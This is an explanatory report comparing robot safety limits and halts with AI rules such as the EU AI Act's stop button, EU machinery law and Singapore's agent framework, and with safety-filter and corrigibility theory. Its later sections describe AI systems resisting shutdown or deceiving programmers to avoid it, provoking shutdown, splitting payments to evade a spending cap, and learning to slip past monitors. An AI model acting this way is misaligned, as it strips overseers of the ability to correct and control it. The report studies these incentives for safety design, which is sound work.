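Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues write that South Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries. Their yearly totals for South Korea range from 27 to 49, whereas Universal Robots counts 169 robot accidents in Germany in 2018. Either the claim is wrong or the two countries count different events.

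Uni Kassel's *Robotik und KI*, a fact sheet on robotics and AI, cites a yearly average of 276 minor and 7 severe accidents in Germany from 2005 to 2012. These figures include automatic machines and transfer lines as well as robots, so the later total of 169 is not evidence that robot accidents declined.

### How companies use robots without fences

Exposure also depends on how closely people work with the robots. *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025), from the manufacturing research institute Fraunhofer IPA, reports on a survey and interviews with 203 industry experts across Europe in winter 2024. Aulon Bajrami, who led the study of protective zones in two production cells, co-wrote it.

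According to the report, 71 per cent of participants are already deploying stationary collaborative robots. However, the chart behind this number shows how likely participants said their facility was to invest in fenceless robots within the next two years. The 71 per cent also includes pilot tests and small numbers of projects, so it is better evidence of interest than of use.

The survey defines a collaborative robot by its intended use, so an arm that halts whenever somebody approaches counts the same as one that holds a part while a person works on it. The survey does not report the share of either arrangement. The Ohio figure cannot supply these shares, because 31 per cent is the uncaged share of injury claims, not of installed robots.

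More than 40 per cent of participants reported using laser scanners, light curtains, or limits on the robot's joints and workspace, while fewer than 5 per cent mentioned touch-sensitive skin or ultrasonic sensors. This suggests that many companies prefer to keep people away from a moving arm. The figures do not show how many of those arms slow down and how many stop, because a scanner can trigger either. Power and force limiting (PFL) may be more common than the figure for skin implies, since some arms detect contact from the current in their motors.

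In two workplaces that Lee and colleagues describe, the operator and the robot share a station but mostly take turns. In the first, the operator loads smartphone camera modules, the robot assembles them, and the operator unloads the result. In the second, the operator loads metal mould cores and collects them after machining. Neither workplace has a barrier, and the operator comes within 2 metres of the robot in the first and within 1.5 metres in the second. The researchers chose these examples with the help of three industry experts, not by sampling workplaces.

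### Hazards that the limits do not catch

A robot can stay within its programmed limits and still injure somebody if the limits no longer fit the task. The injury counts are not broken down by safety settings, so they do not show how often this happens, though the formulas show how large the errors can be.

Sharp tools are the simplest case. Suppose an arm holding a screwdriver presses on the back of a trapped hand with 140 newtons, the force limit for lasting contact. If the tip has an area of 0.1 square centimetres, the average pressure is 1,400 newtons per square centimetre, more than seven times the pressure limit of 190. To respect that limit, the force would have to stay below 19 newtons. A controller that measures only force cannot distinguish the screwdriver from a padded gripper. A sharp workpiece creates the same problem, even if the tool is blunt.

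Changing a robot's program can be just as dangerous. The 9.5-kilogram robot in the earlier examples may move at 1.36 metres per second where it can hit only a hand that is free to recoil. If a technician later changes the path so that the arm comes down onto a table at the same speed, the force on a trapped hand would peak at about 1,150 newtons in the spring model, four times the limit for the first half second. A checksum on the safety settings would not detect this, because only the path has changed.

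Wrong settings affect SSM as well. Suppose an integrator sets the scanner to stop the arm when a person is 0.66 metres away, which is enough when the arm moves at 0.25 metres per second. Somebody then raises the arm's speed to 1.0 metre per second to meet a production target but leaves the scanner unchanged. A worker who keeps walking towards the arm would meet it while it was still moving at about 0.4 metres per second, even if all the allowances in the calculation were available as spare distance. A separate speed monitoring function set to 0.25 metres per second would prevent this. If somebody raises that setting too, its checksum changes, but this helps only if another person checks it.

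The belief that a robot sold as collaborative is safe in any task makes all three mistakes more likely. It may outlast the term "collaborative robot", which ISO dropped in 2025. A buyer who trusts the label has little reason to reassess the robot after changing its gripper. The belief may also affect people who had no part in setting up the robot. In Ohio, temporary employment agencies accounted for 114 robot-related claims, 98 of them from people working in manufacturing. Suresh and colleagues note that temporary workers often lack safety training and do not know the workplace well. They may have no way of knowing whether an unfenced arm will slow down, stop or keep moving when they reach past it.

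Researchers have examined collisions extensively but know less about cognitive risks and emotional stress, according to *Work health and safety risks and harms of cobots*, an Australian report from the Centre for Work Health and Safety.

### Whether assessments catch them

Defenders of continuous limiting reply that these are failures of assessment. According to DGUV, companies can set up and test a workplace with collaborative robots so that the effect of any collision stays tolerable. This is a fair answer to the examples above, since an integrator who assessed the screwdriver and measured the new path would find the pressure and force too high. But the assurance covers only the assessed arrangement, and it is no more reliable than the assessment.

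There is little evidence on the quality of assessments, and it is not very encouraging. Lee and colleagues examined three assessments from large electronics manufacturers. The one for the camera module line listed 27 hazards, 20 of which needed immediate measures such as protective equipment. The operator on that line wears a helmet, goggles and earplugs, none of which protects the hands, the part of the body that robots injured most often in the Korean data. None of the three assessments covered the operators' personal or psychological traits, although the researchers think these contributed to about two thirds of the 369 accidents.

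Accident data can improve risk scoring. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* proposes a severity scale that accounts for the finger amputations and pinching injuries in the OSHA reports. Even with a better scale, the assessor must still notice that a finger can reach a gap.

In the Fraunhofer IPA survey, 53 per cent of participants with experience of risk assessment considered current safety technology inadequate for reducing the risks of fenceless robots. Their reasons included cost, poor awareness of the surroundings and difficulty in dealing with parts and tools. As difficulties with the assessment itself, 72 per cent of those who answered cited a lack of data and tools, and 60 per cent cited a lack of qualified people or the high cost of hiring them. In interviews, experts said that safety compliance can take more than 20 per cent of the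 engineering effort for a fenceless application in a large company.

The interviewees also wanted assessments to focus more on what people are likely to do and less on theoretical scenarios. This could make assessments cheaper, and it need not weaken them if assessors use accident records to decide what is likely. One of the typical accidents in the Korean data happens when a worker reaches in to clear a jam without stopping the robot, which may look unlikely on paper.

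Over half of the surveyed experts look to AI-based safety systems for help, for instance in predicting what a person will do next. The University of Kassel warns that the behavior of such systems can be hard to predict, and that established product safety procedures cannot measure how well they reduce risk. An AI-based sensor might therefore detect a hand that a scanner misses, but the integrator might still be unable to show how reliably it does so.

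Accident reports could show whether assessments work. Suresh and colleagues recommend that the reports include the robot's model number, but that would not be enough, because the same arm can run behind a fence in one factory and beside a person in another. Investigators would also need to record the safety method, the tool, the settings in force and the date of the last assessment. Employers would need to log how many hours people spend within the robot's reach.

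## What rules for AI systems require: a halt, limits, or both

Rules for AI systems include both halts and limits, though mostly in different texts. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop certain systems. EU machinery law requires a learning machine to have stops and to stay within a set task and space. Singapore's guidance for AI agents relies mainly on limits that a company sets in advance. None of these texts gives a figure comparable to ISO's force limits.

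### The stop button in the AI Act

The strictest duties in the AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for recruitment or biometric identification and AI that serves as a safety part of a regulated product. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text on human oversight as of 27 July 2026, requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand and monitor it, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. Under paragraph 4(e), they must also be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

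The stop that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires is an emergency stop in robot terms, because a person triggers it. The article does not require a protective stop or set a general limit on what the system may do while it runs. The closest it comes to a limit is paragraph 5, on remote biometric identification. The system may keep producing matches, but nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Even this rule has exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum work.

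The stop requirement is also flexible. All of paragraph 4 applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and it calls for a way to intervene in the system or interrupt it. A provider whose system only ranks job applications might argue that a way to correct the ranking is enough.

Article 14 sets no maximum stopping time or reliability grade, and does not define a safe state. Suppose an AI agent handling job applications sends 20 rejection emails a minute. A supervisor takes five minutes to notice a mistake and press the stop button, and the agent spends another minute finishing its queue. By then 120 emails have gone out, and nobody can recall them. The agent has halted as the law requires, but the harm depended on the sending rate and the delay, which Article 14 does not limit. A robot arm's manufacturer has to measure the corresponding delay.

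These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also exempts high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of such systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

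Whether an AI agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. An agent that screens job applicants would normally qualify, while one that writes software or books travel generally would not, no matter how many steps it takes without supervision.

### Limits for machines that learn

The closest legal parallel to a robot limit is in the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Section 1.2.1 of its Annex III sets extra requirements for the control systems of machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and work with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must not cause such a machine to perform actions "beyond its defined task and movement space". It must also be possible "at all times" to correct the machine to keep it safe.

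The first of these duties is a limit, since the machine can keep working as long as it stays within its defined task and movement space. The movement space is easy to check, because a manufacturer can confine a packing arm to a box-shaped volume above its table and measure whether the arm ever leaves it. The task is harder to check. If the arm learns to stack cartons in a new way, somebody has to decide whether that is still the same task.

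This limit also differs from those in the robot standards because it restricts where the machine acts, but not how fast or how hard. An arm could therefore hit a worker at full speed without leaving its permitted space. A separate section of the annex covers contact and requires prevention suited to shared workspaces, but it leaves speeds and forces to the manufacturer's risk assessment.

The duty to allow correction fits neither category neatly, because the regulation allows an operator to correct a machine either by halting it and changing its program or by adjusting it while it runs.

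Another rule in section 1.2.1 protects the limits of safety functions on all machines. The manufacturer must establish these limits in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Suppose a learning arm's records show that it packs faster when people can come closer before the scanner triggers a stop. The arm must not be able to shorten that distance on its own. The checksums in ISO's 2025 edition reveal changed settings, whereas this rule requires the manufacturer to prevent hazardous changes.

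The regulation also requires stops in addition to these limits. The normal stop control must take priority over the start controls, and if a machine stops with its power on, the control system must check that it stays stopped, as in a monitored standstill. A protective device that is no longer fully effective must give a stop command. Most machines also need an emergency stop, except where one would not reduce the risk. The emergency stop must work as quickly as possible without creating further risks, and the regulation describes it as "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them".

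EU machinery law requires both limits and an emergency stop. Guards, limits and automatic stops provide the everyday protection, and the emergency stop is a backup in case they fail. Article 14 of the AI Act takes a milder version of this approach by giving human oversight a particular role where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements. Those requirements cover matters such as risk management and accuracy, but they do not confine a system to a defined task.

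Machinery normally has a drive system and at least one moving part, so the machinery rule does not cover an AI agent that works only through software, unless the software performs a safety function for a machine. None of the regulation's 38 general definitions covers "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the duty to stay within a defined task applies to a robot whose control program is trained in advance and then frozen by the manufacturer.

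When a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, the regulation requires its stricter assessment procedures, which involve an outside body. A type of machine can be listed for these procedures because, among other reasons, standards are missing or the methods of assessing its risks are uncertain. Both reasons apply to learning systems.

### Which law covers an AI-controlled robot

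Until July 2026, a robot with an AI-based safety system was due to fall under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus ended this overlap, so Article 14 and the AI Act's other technical duties no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, notes that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

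The requirements that a learning robot stay within its task and space and have an emergency stop will apply about a year and a half before the AI Act's duties on matters such as over-reliance bind its manufacturer. For an AI system that screens job applicants, the law will require a halt but no comparable limit.

According to the recitals of the Omnibus, an AI system performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A camera system that detects hands near a blade would qualify. A program that plans a robot arm's path to save time probably would not, because the recitals exclude systems intended solely to optimise performance. Yet the path affects how close the arm comes to people and how often it has to slow down.

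### Singapore's guidance for AI agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) addresses AI agents directly in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, first published in January 2026 and updated to version 1.5 in May. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes the framework as a best-practice guide, so companies can choose whether to follow it.

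The framework advises companies to set three limits before an agent starts work:

- Tools and data. The agent gets only the access it needs for its task. A coding assistant with up-to-date software documentation, for instance, may not need to search the web.
- Autonomy. For routine processes, the agent follows a fixed procedure instead of planning every step itself.
- Area of impact. The agent runs in a closed environment with limited access to networks and data, especially for risky tasks such as executing code.

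IMDA prefers limits that do not depend on the agent's cooperation. A company that wants to keep an agent from using a tool should block access to it, because instructing the agent not to use it is less reliable.

Most of these measures are more like a fence around a robot than a continuous limit on its speed or force. They can keep an agent out of the payment system, but an agent with access can make payments as fast as the system allows. A limit on the rate of tool use is closer to a robot's speed limit. IMDA recommends such limits but suggests no values.

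The framework also contains two kinds of halt. Companies should be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline, and they should define checkpoints where the agent waits for a person's approval. Checkpoints typically come before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting data or making a payment, and when an agent does something unusual. If no supervisor is reachable, the system should refuse the action by default. A checkpoint combines a halt with a limit, because the agent works freely until it reaches a point that the company set in advance.

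IMDA chose this mixture partly because it considers continuous human oversight of all agent work impractical at scale. It also warns that reviewers get tired of alerts and come to trust a system that has worked well before. It therefore recommends measuring how often reviewers reject an action and how long they take. Very few rejections, or very fast approvals, may mean that reviewers are no longer checking carefully.

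The framework includes two companies' accounts of applying this approach. One of them, Dayos, which automates business software, sorted its internal IT requests by how severe a mistake would be, whether it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer has to approve it. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. Dayos does not report how often the agent makes mistakes on the requests it handles alone, so its account is not evidence that the method works.

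Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that caps the total bank transfer at base salary plus a margin. This cap is the closest example in these rules and guides to a force limit, because it has a quantity, a unit and a value. But the company chose the value itself, for one task, and already knew roughly what the total should be.

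### Shutdown duties in California

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, the best-known American attempt to require a halt, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down promptly, during training as well as use, but only for models and copies under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The robot standards likewise account for the harm a halt can cause.

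A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It does not include the shutdown duty, though a developer may still describe a shutdown procedure in its framework.

### How precise the rules are

| Rule | Halt or limit | Figure or test method | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Halt | None | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
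| Machinery Regulation, task and movement space | Limit | None; the manufacturer defines both | Applies from January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, emergency stop | Halt, as a backup | "As quickly as possible" | Applies from January 2027 |
| Singapore, tools, autonomy and impact | Limit | None; the company decides | Voluntary |
| Singapore, human checkpoints | Both | None; the company decides | Voluntary |
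| California, Senate Bill 1047 | Halt | None | Vetoed in 2024 |
| ISO 10218-2:2025 | Both | Distance formula, force and pressure values, measurement method | Voluntary standard |

Where the laws contain numbers, these mostly determine who or what is covered. The Machinery Regulation lists hand-loaded metal presses that travel more than 6 millimetres at more than 30 millimetres per second, but only to determine how the manufacturer must have them assessed. Senate Bill 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over 100 million dollars. Such thresholds determine how strict the duties are without limiting how the system may behave, as does the line between Class I and Class II robots.

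EU product law normally leaves the figures to standards, as the Machinery Directive did for robots, so it would be unfair to fault the laws alone for this. It is therefore fairer to compare ISO's robot standards with the standards for AI, many of which are not ready. The Omnibus recitals give the delay in preparing them as one reason compliance with the AI Act has been harder than expected. EUROGIP reports that the Machinery Regulation has no harmonised standards on AI yet either. Until it does, manufacturers may use AI Act standards where these exist.

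The robot standards went through a similar stage between 2011 and 2016, before ISO supplied its formulas and force limits.

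## Whether limits of this kind can be set for AI systems: the theory

ISO could write formulas for robots because engineers can measure an arm's speed, its distance from people and its stopping time. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines, has a more general tool called a safety filter, which changes a system's proposed actions only as much as needed to keep it within its limits. Some control researchers want to extend safety filters from robots to chatbots and AI agents. Other researchers have focused on whether a capable AI system would let people use its off switch.

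### The case for continuous limiting

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue in *Human-AI Safety* that avoiding failures cannot be the only aim, because people could achieve that by never turning the system on. They want a safety filter that overrides an AI system only at the last moment when it can still prevent harm. If an AI agent is paying 10,000 invoices and one looks doubtful, a filter can hold back that payment while the agent continues with the rest, whereas a halt also delays the other invoices until somebody restarts the agent.

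That drawback may make people reluctant to press a stop button, and they may press it too late. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a self-driving car that approaches stationary traffic on a highway. Accelerating can make a collision unavoidable before it happens. A car that travels at 30 metres per second and can slow by 7 metres per second every second needs about 64 metres to stop. If a supervisor presses the button 50 metres from the traffic, the car will still hit it at about 14 metres per second. An automatic stop triggered at 64 metres would work, but only because somebody had calculated that distance beforehand, whereas a filter calculates it continuously.

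The second example is a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot recommends putting a bowl in the microwave, and the child uses a metal one. Adding a few words to the first answer to specify a microwave-safe bowl would have prevented the danger, whereas ending the conversation once the metal sparks achieves nothing.

Halting can also cause harm. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of these methods in robotics, lists falling out of the sky among the failures that a drone must never have, and cutting its motors in flight would cause that. Similarly, a software agent that halts halfway through moving customer records to a new database may leave some records in both places and others in neither.

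### How a safety filter works

The designer first lists the failures that the system must never reach, such as a collision. The safe set excludes these failures and also any situation that will lead to one whatever the system does next. Hsu and colleagues mention a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it, which has left the safe set even though it has not crashed yet.

One common type of filter, the control barrier function, has three parts:

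- A margin, h(x), where x is the current state of the system and its surroundings. The margin is zero or more everywhere in the safe set.
- A condition on how fast the margin may shrink: dh/dt ≥ −α × h(x). The smaller the remaining margin, the more slowly it may fall. The constant α sets how strict the condition is.
- A correction. Out of all the commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the command that the system proposed. If the proposed command already meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone.

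Suppose a robot arm must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still. The margin is the distance minus 0.5 metres, and it shrinks at the arm's approach speed. With α set to 1 per second, the condition becomes approach speed ≤ 1/s × (distance − 0.5 m). The table shows what happens to an arm programmed to move at 0.8 metres per second.

| Distance from the person | Highest permitted approach speed | Speed after the filter |
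|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The arm slows down smoothly and never quite reaches the half-metre line. A larger α lets it brake later. Parma and colleagues set the equivalent constant to 9.65 in their robot experiments. In the simple example, that value would allow 2.4 metres per second at a distance of 0.75 metres, which is far too fast. It works in their controller because their margin already allows for the robot's braking.

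The simple example also assumes that the arm can brake as quickly as its limit falls. An arm that follows the limit at 1.0 metre per second has to slow down by 1 metre per second every second, and one with weaker brakes will exceed the limit. If the person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second from a distance of 1.5 metres, the margin shrinks too fast even when the arm stands still, so the arm would have to back away at 0.6 metres per second. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) is less demanding, because it only requires the robot to stop before contact. Zanella and colleagues ask what a stationary robot could possibly do to stay "safe" when somebody runs into it.

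According to Hsu and colleagues, every safety filter can be viewed as relying on a fallback policy, a way of acting that keeps the system safe from its current state. Some filters use this policy explicitly. Before each action, they simulate taking it and then switching immediately to the fallback policy. If the simulation reaches a known fallback state, such as a standstill, without a failure on the way, the filter permits the action. Otherwise it applies the fallback policy, which it already confirmed at the previous step. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such designs by the range of situations in which the filter does not intervene.

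The filter might never use the fallback policy, but it has to keep it available. For a robot arm, the fallback is normally braking to a standstill, so this form of continuous limiting needs a working stop, just as SSM does.

Bajcsy and Fisac apply the same structure to AI systems that interact with people. They prove that a filtered system never enters a state it classifies as a failure, whatever the underlying AI model proposes. The proof requires that the system starts in a safe state, that the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback policy will work, and that people behave within an assumed range. It also covers only failures the system can recognise, and Bajcsy and Fisac note that a chatbot may not detect that a remark has hurt somebody.

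In practice, designers would have to train the monitor and the fallback policy on data, and both would be approximate. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which would not rule out very rare disasters. When they wrote, researchers had built safety filters only for physical machines whose behaviour they could describe with a few quantities, such as position and speed.

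### The case for the halt

Stopping a system requires no margin and no list of possible failures. A worker who smells burning insulation can press the emergency stop without knowing what has gone wrong or whether any limit covers it. Suppose a company limits an AI agent's spending and the number of records it may read, and the agent starts sending insulting emails to customers. Neither limit applies, but a supervisor who sees the emails can still stop the agent.

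Supporters of filters accept this restriction. Hsu and colleagues write that a guarantee covers a specified class of failures under stated operating conditions, and that people who expect "absolute safety" have misunderstood it. The guarantee doesn't apply if engineers specify the wrong conditions, and it doesn't cover any failure they leave off the list.

Filters are also hard to compute. The exact method for finding the largest possible safe set works only for systems with up to about six continuous variables, according to Hsu and colleagues. An ordinary six-jointed arm has twelve, a position and a speed for each joint, not counting those needed to describe the person beside it. Engineers therefore use approximations or smaller safe sets, which make the robot more cautious than it needs to be. In what roboticists call the "freezing robot" problem, a robot that assumes the worst about everybody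 nearby hardly moves, so its limits prevent as much useful work as a halt would.

A halt works only if somebody notices the problem in time and the halted system is harmless. Making the halted state harmless is usually easier than listing every possible failure, since the designer needs to understand only one state, but it can still be difficult. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call defining safe shutdown behaviour "a difficult problem in its own right". An AI system also must not prevent the halt, which is not a concern with a packing arm.

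### Whether an AI system would let people switch it off

Soares and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, keeps its shutdown button working or reports a fault, and passes these properties on to any new systems it builds. They argue that a system with almost any goal will achieve more of it by continuing to run. If the system can plan, it therefore has a reason to disable the button, talk people out of pressing it, or build another system without one.

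One possible remedy is to reward the system for shutting down when somebody presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that this reward causes problems if it is too small or too large. Suppose an agent expects a value of 100 if it keeps running and 60 if people shut it down, and there is an even chance that they will. Its expected value is 80. Suppose it can reduce the chance of a shutdown to 10 per cent by misleading its programmers, though doing so lowers the value of continuing to run to 95. Its expected value then rises to 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60, or 91.5, so an agent that maximises expected value will mislead them.

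Raising the shutdown reward to 140 reverses the problem. Leaving the button alone is now worth 120, but behaving badly enough to make a shutdown 90 per cent likely, again with a penalty of 5, is worth 135.5. Soares and colleagues warn that the agent might deliberately do harm to get people to press the button.

If both outcomes are worth exactly 100, the agent gains nothing by influencing the decision. But an agent that is indifferent to its shutdown button has no reason to repair it when it breaks. In 2015 Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five of their requirements: shutting down on command, not preventing the command, not provoking it, passing the behaviour on to new agents, and otherwise doing its job.

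A different approach is to make the machine unsure of what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which a robot has three options. It can act without consulting the person. It can propose the action and wait for the person to permit it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of zero. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but doesn't know exactly what that is.

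Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting directly has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If the person always decides correctly, she permits the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10, or 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, because it can learn from her decision.

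The result depends on both the robot's uncertainty and the person's judgement. If the person decides wrongly one time in ten, waiting is still worth 5, compared with 2 for acting directly. But if the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting directly is worth 9 and waiting for the same person is worth only 8.5, so the robot acts without consulting her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is fairly certain of what it should do and the toddler is not, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

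That conclusion is sensible for the toddler but less comforting when the robot is confident and wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve and that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic. It finds that five statistics determine the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and human errors.

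Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection to relying on uncertainty. They argued that a system's uncertainty helps only if it covers the possibility that its programmers set the wrong goal. Suppose programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what that involves. The system may be quite unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and use new evidence to decide. Soares and colleagues would still expect it to resist attempts to stop it from drugging people.

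Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposes making shutdown the system's goal. A system that gained access to its own off button would press it, so a dangerous ability to escape control would lead to shutdown instead of harm. The objection about provocation arises here, because such a system might manipulate people into turning it off. Goldstein considers this problem less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

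These arguments concern agents that calculate expected values and pick the best option. Experiments are needed to find out how far today's AI models behave this way.

### Whether it would accept limits

If a limit keeps a system from achieving more of its goal, the system has a reason to get around it, just as it has a reason to avoid being halted. For example, a company might cap an agent's payments at 500 dollars each and find that the agent pays a 2,000-dollar bill in four instalments, each within the cap.

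The incentive can be even stronger for a limit than for a halt. Suppose an agent's work is worth 100 a day. A 1 per cent chance of being switched off for the day reduces the expected value of that work by 1, whereas a cap that blocks a tenth of the work reduces it by 10 every day. A cap set well above what the task requires blocks none of the work and so gives the agent no such incentive, but it also restrains the agent less if something goes wrong.

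Soares and colleagues reject adding penalties for deception to a system that would otherwise benefit from deceiving people, because the penalty gives the system a reason to look for methods that its definition of deception does not cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element instead of changing the heating coil. They consider it unwise to build a system that has an incentive to resist its creators but cannot, because one that is smarter than people might find a way around restrictions that looked solid. The same concern applies to both spending caps and shutdown buttons.

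Supporters of safety filters can reply that their proof does not require the AI system's cooperation. It holds for any commands, including the worst possible ones, provided the monitor, the model of the system and the fallback policy are sound and out of the AI system's reach. Bajcsy and Fisac insist on a secure mechanism that unauthorised parties cannot remove or alter. A power switch in another room has the same advantage. The incentive problem therefore favours any mechanism that the AI system cannot tamper with, deceive or bypass, whether it limits the system or halts it.

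A system may run into its limits thousands of times a day, whereas people rarely press an emergency stop, so a system has many more chances to learn how a limit works than how a stop works. Hsu and colleagues describe robots whose designers deliberately train them to take the filter into account, so that they trigger fewer interventions and work more smoothly. However, training that rewards a system for avoiding interventions could also reward it for finding harmful actions that the monitor misses.

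### Limits on side effects

All the limits so far require somebody to name the quantity to be limited. Turner and colleagues tried to avoid this with attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises an agent for changing what it could achieve afterwards, on the assumption that most damage closes off some options. The designer gives the agent its main task and a set of auxiliary goals. For each possible action, the agent calculates how well it could still pursue each auxiliary goal, and compares the result with doing nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula:

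adjusted reward = task reward − λ × (sum of the changes / scale)

Both losses and gains count as changes, so an agent that acquires an administrator's password is also penalized. The scale can be the total value of the auxiliary goals if the agent does nothing, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose an agent has to free up disk space. If it does nothing, it can achieve values of 10 and 6 on two auxiliary goals, so the scale is their sum, 16. Deleting an old folder earns a task reward of 5 but reduces those values to 2 and 3, a total change of 11. Moving the folder to an archive earns 4 and reduces only the first value, to 9, a total change of 1.

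| Weight of the penalty (λ) | Delete | Archive | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 0 | Delete |
| 2 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 0 | Archive |
| 100 | −63.8 | −2.3 | 0 | Do nothing |

The auxiliary goals need not relate to what people care about. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the method produced cautious but effective behaviour even when the researchers generated the auxiliary goals at random. These tests used gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares.

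Overman and Bayati identify three weaknesses in the original method. The agent has to calculate the best it could do for every auxiliary goal, there is no principled way to choose λ, and nothing guarantees how often harm will occur. In the example, the choice of λ matters because a value of 1 permits the deletion and a value of 100 paralyses the agent. The penalty is also not a true limit, because with λ at 2, raising the task reward for deletion from 5 to 6 is enough to make the agent delete the folder again.

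Overman and Bayati avoid the first problem by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models or simple rules. Their version adjusts λ after every action. If the target is a harm rate of 5 per cent, each harmful action raises λ by 0.95 of a step and each harmless one lowers it by 0.05 of a step, so nineteen harmless actions cancel out one harmful one. They prove that the long-run average loss will not exceed the target, even if the situations the agent meets are chosen to defeat it.

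A limit on the average is much weaker than a robot's force limit, which applies to each contact separately. Over 10,000 actions, a 5 per cent target allows about 500 harmful ones. The method caps the loss from any single action at 1, so wiping a company's archive counts no more than any other action with a loss of 1. It also raises λ only after the loss has occurred. The proof requires a baseline action, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person, that is harmless enough to fall back on.

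### Six conditions that robot limits rely on

Robot speed and force limits work because six conditions hold reasonably well in a factory. The next table applies these conditions to a robot arm controlled by a learned AI model, a software agent that handles a company's records and payments, and a chatbot that gives personal advice.

| Condition | Robot arm with a learned model | Software agent | Chat adviser |
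|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable quantity | Yes | For counts and amounts | Hardly |
| A threshold based on evidence about people | For contact | No | No |
| Predictable dynamics | For the arm | In a closed test system | No |
| An independent monitor | Yes | For access and rates | Only another AI model |
| A reachable fallback state | Usually | Until an irreversible step | Not for every user |
| A machine that does not work against its limits | Not assured | Not assured | Not assured |

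The robot arm meets the first condition well because its sensors measure speed and force in the same way whatever program is choosing the movements. A software agent's emails, payments and file accesses are just as easy to count, but the count is a poor measure of harm. One email with a patient's medical file attached can do more damage than 500 newsletters. Most of the harm from a chat adviser happens in the user's life after the conversation, where the system cannot observe it.

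The lack of data for setting thresholds is a bigger gap. ISO's pressure limits may be debatable, but they come from tests on people. Nobody has comparable data on how many wrong payments or how much bad advice a customer can tolerate. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest four ways for an AI system to learn what it must avoid: written rules, common sense extracted from AI models, direct feedback from a user, and inference from the user's behaviour. These methods could reveal that a user has a severe allergy, which makes a recipe dangerous for her. They help identify harms, but they don't provide a numerical limit on how much harm is tolerable.

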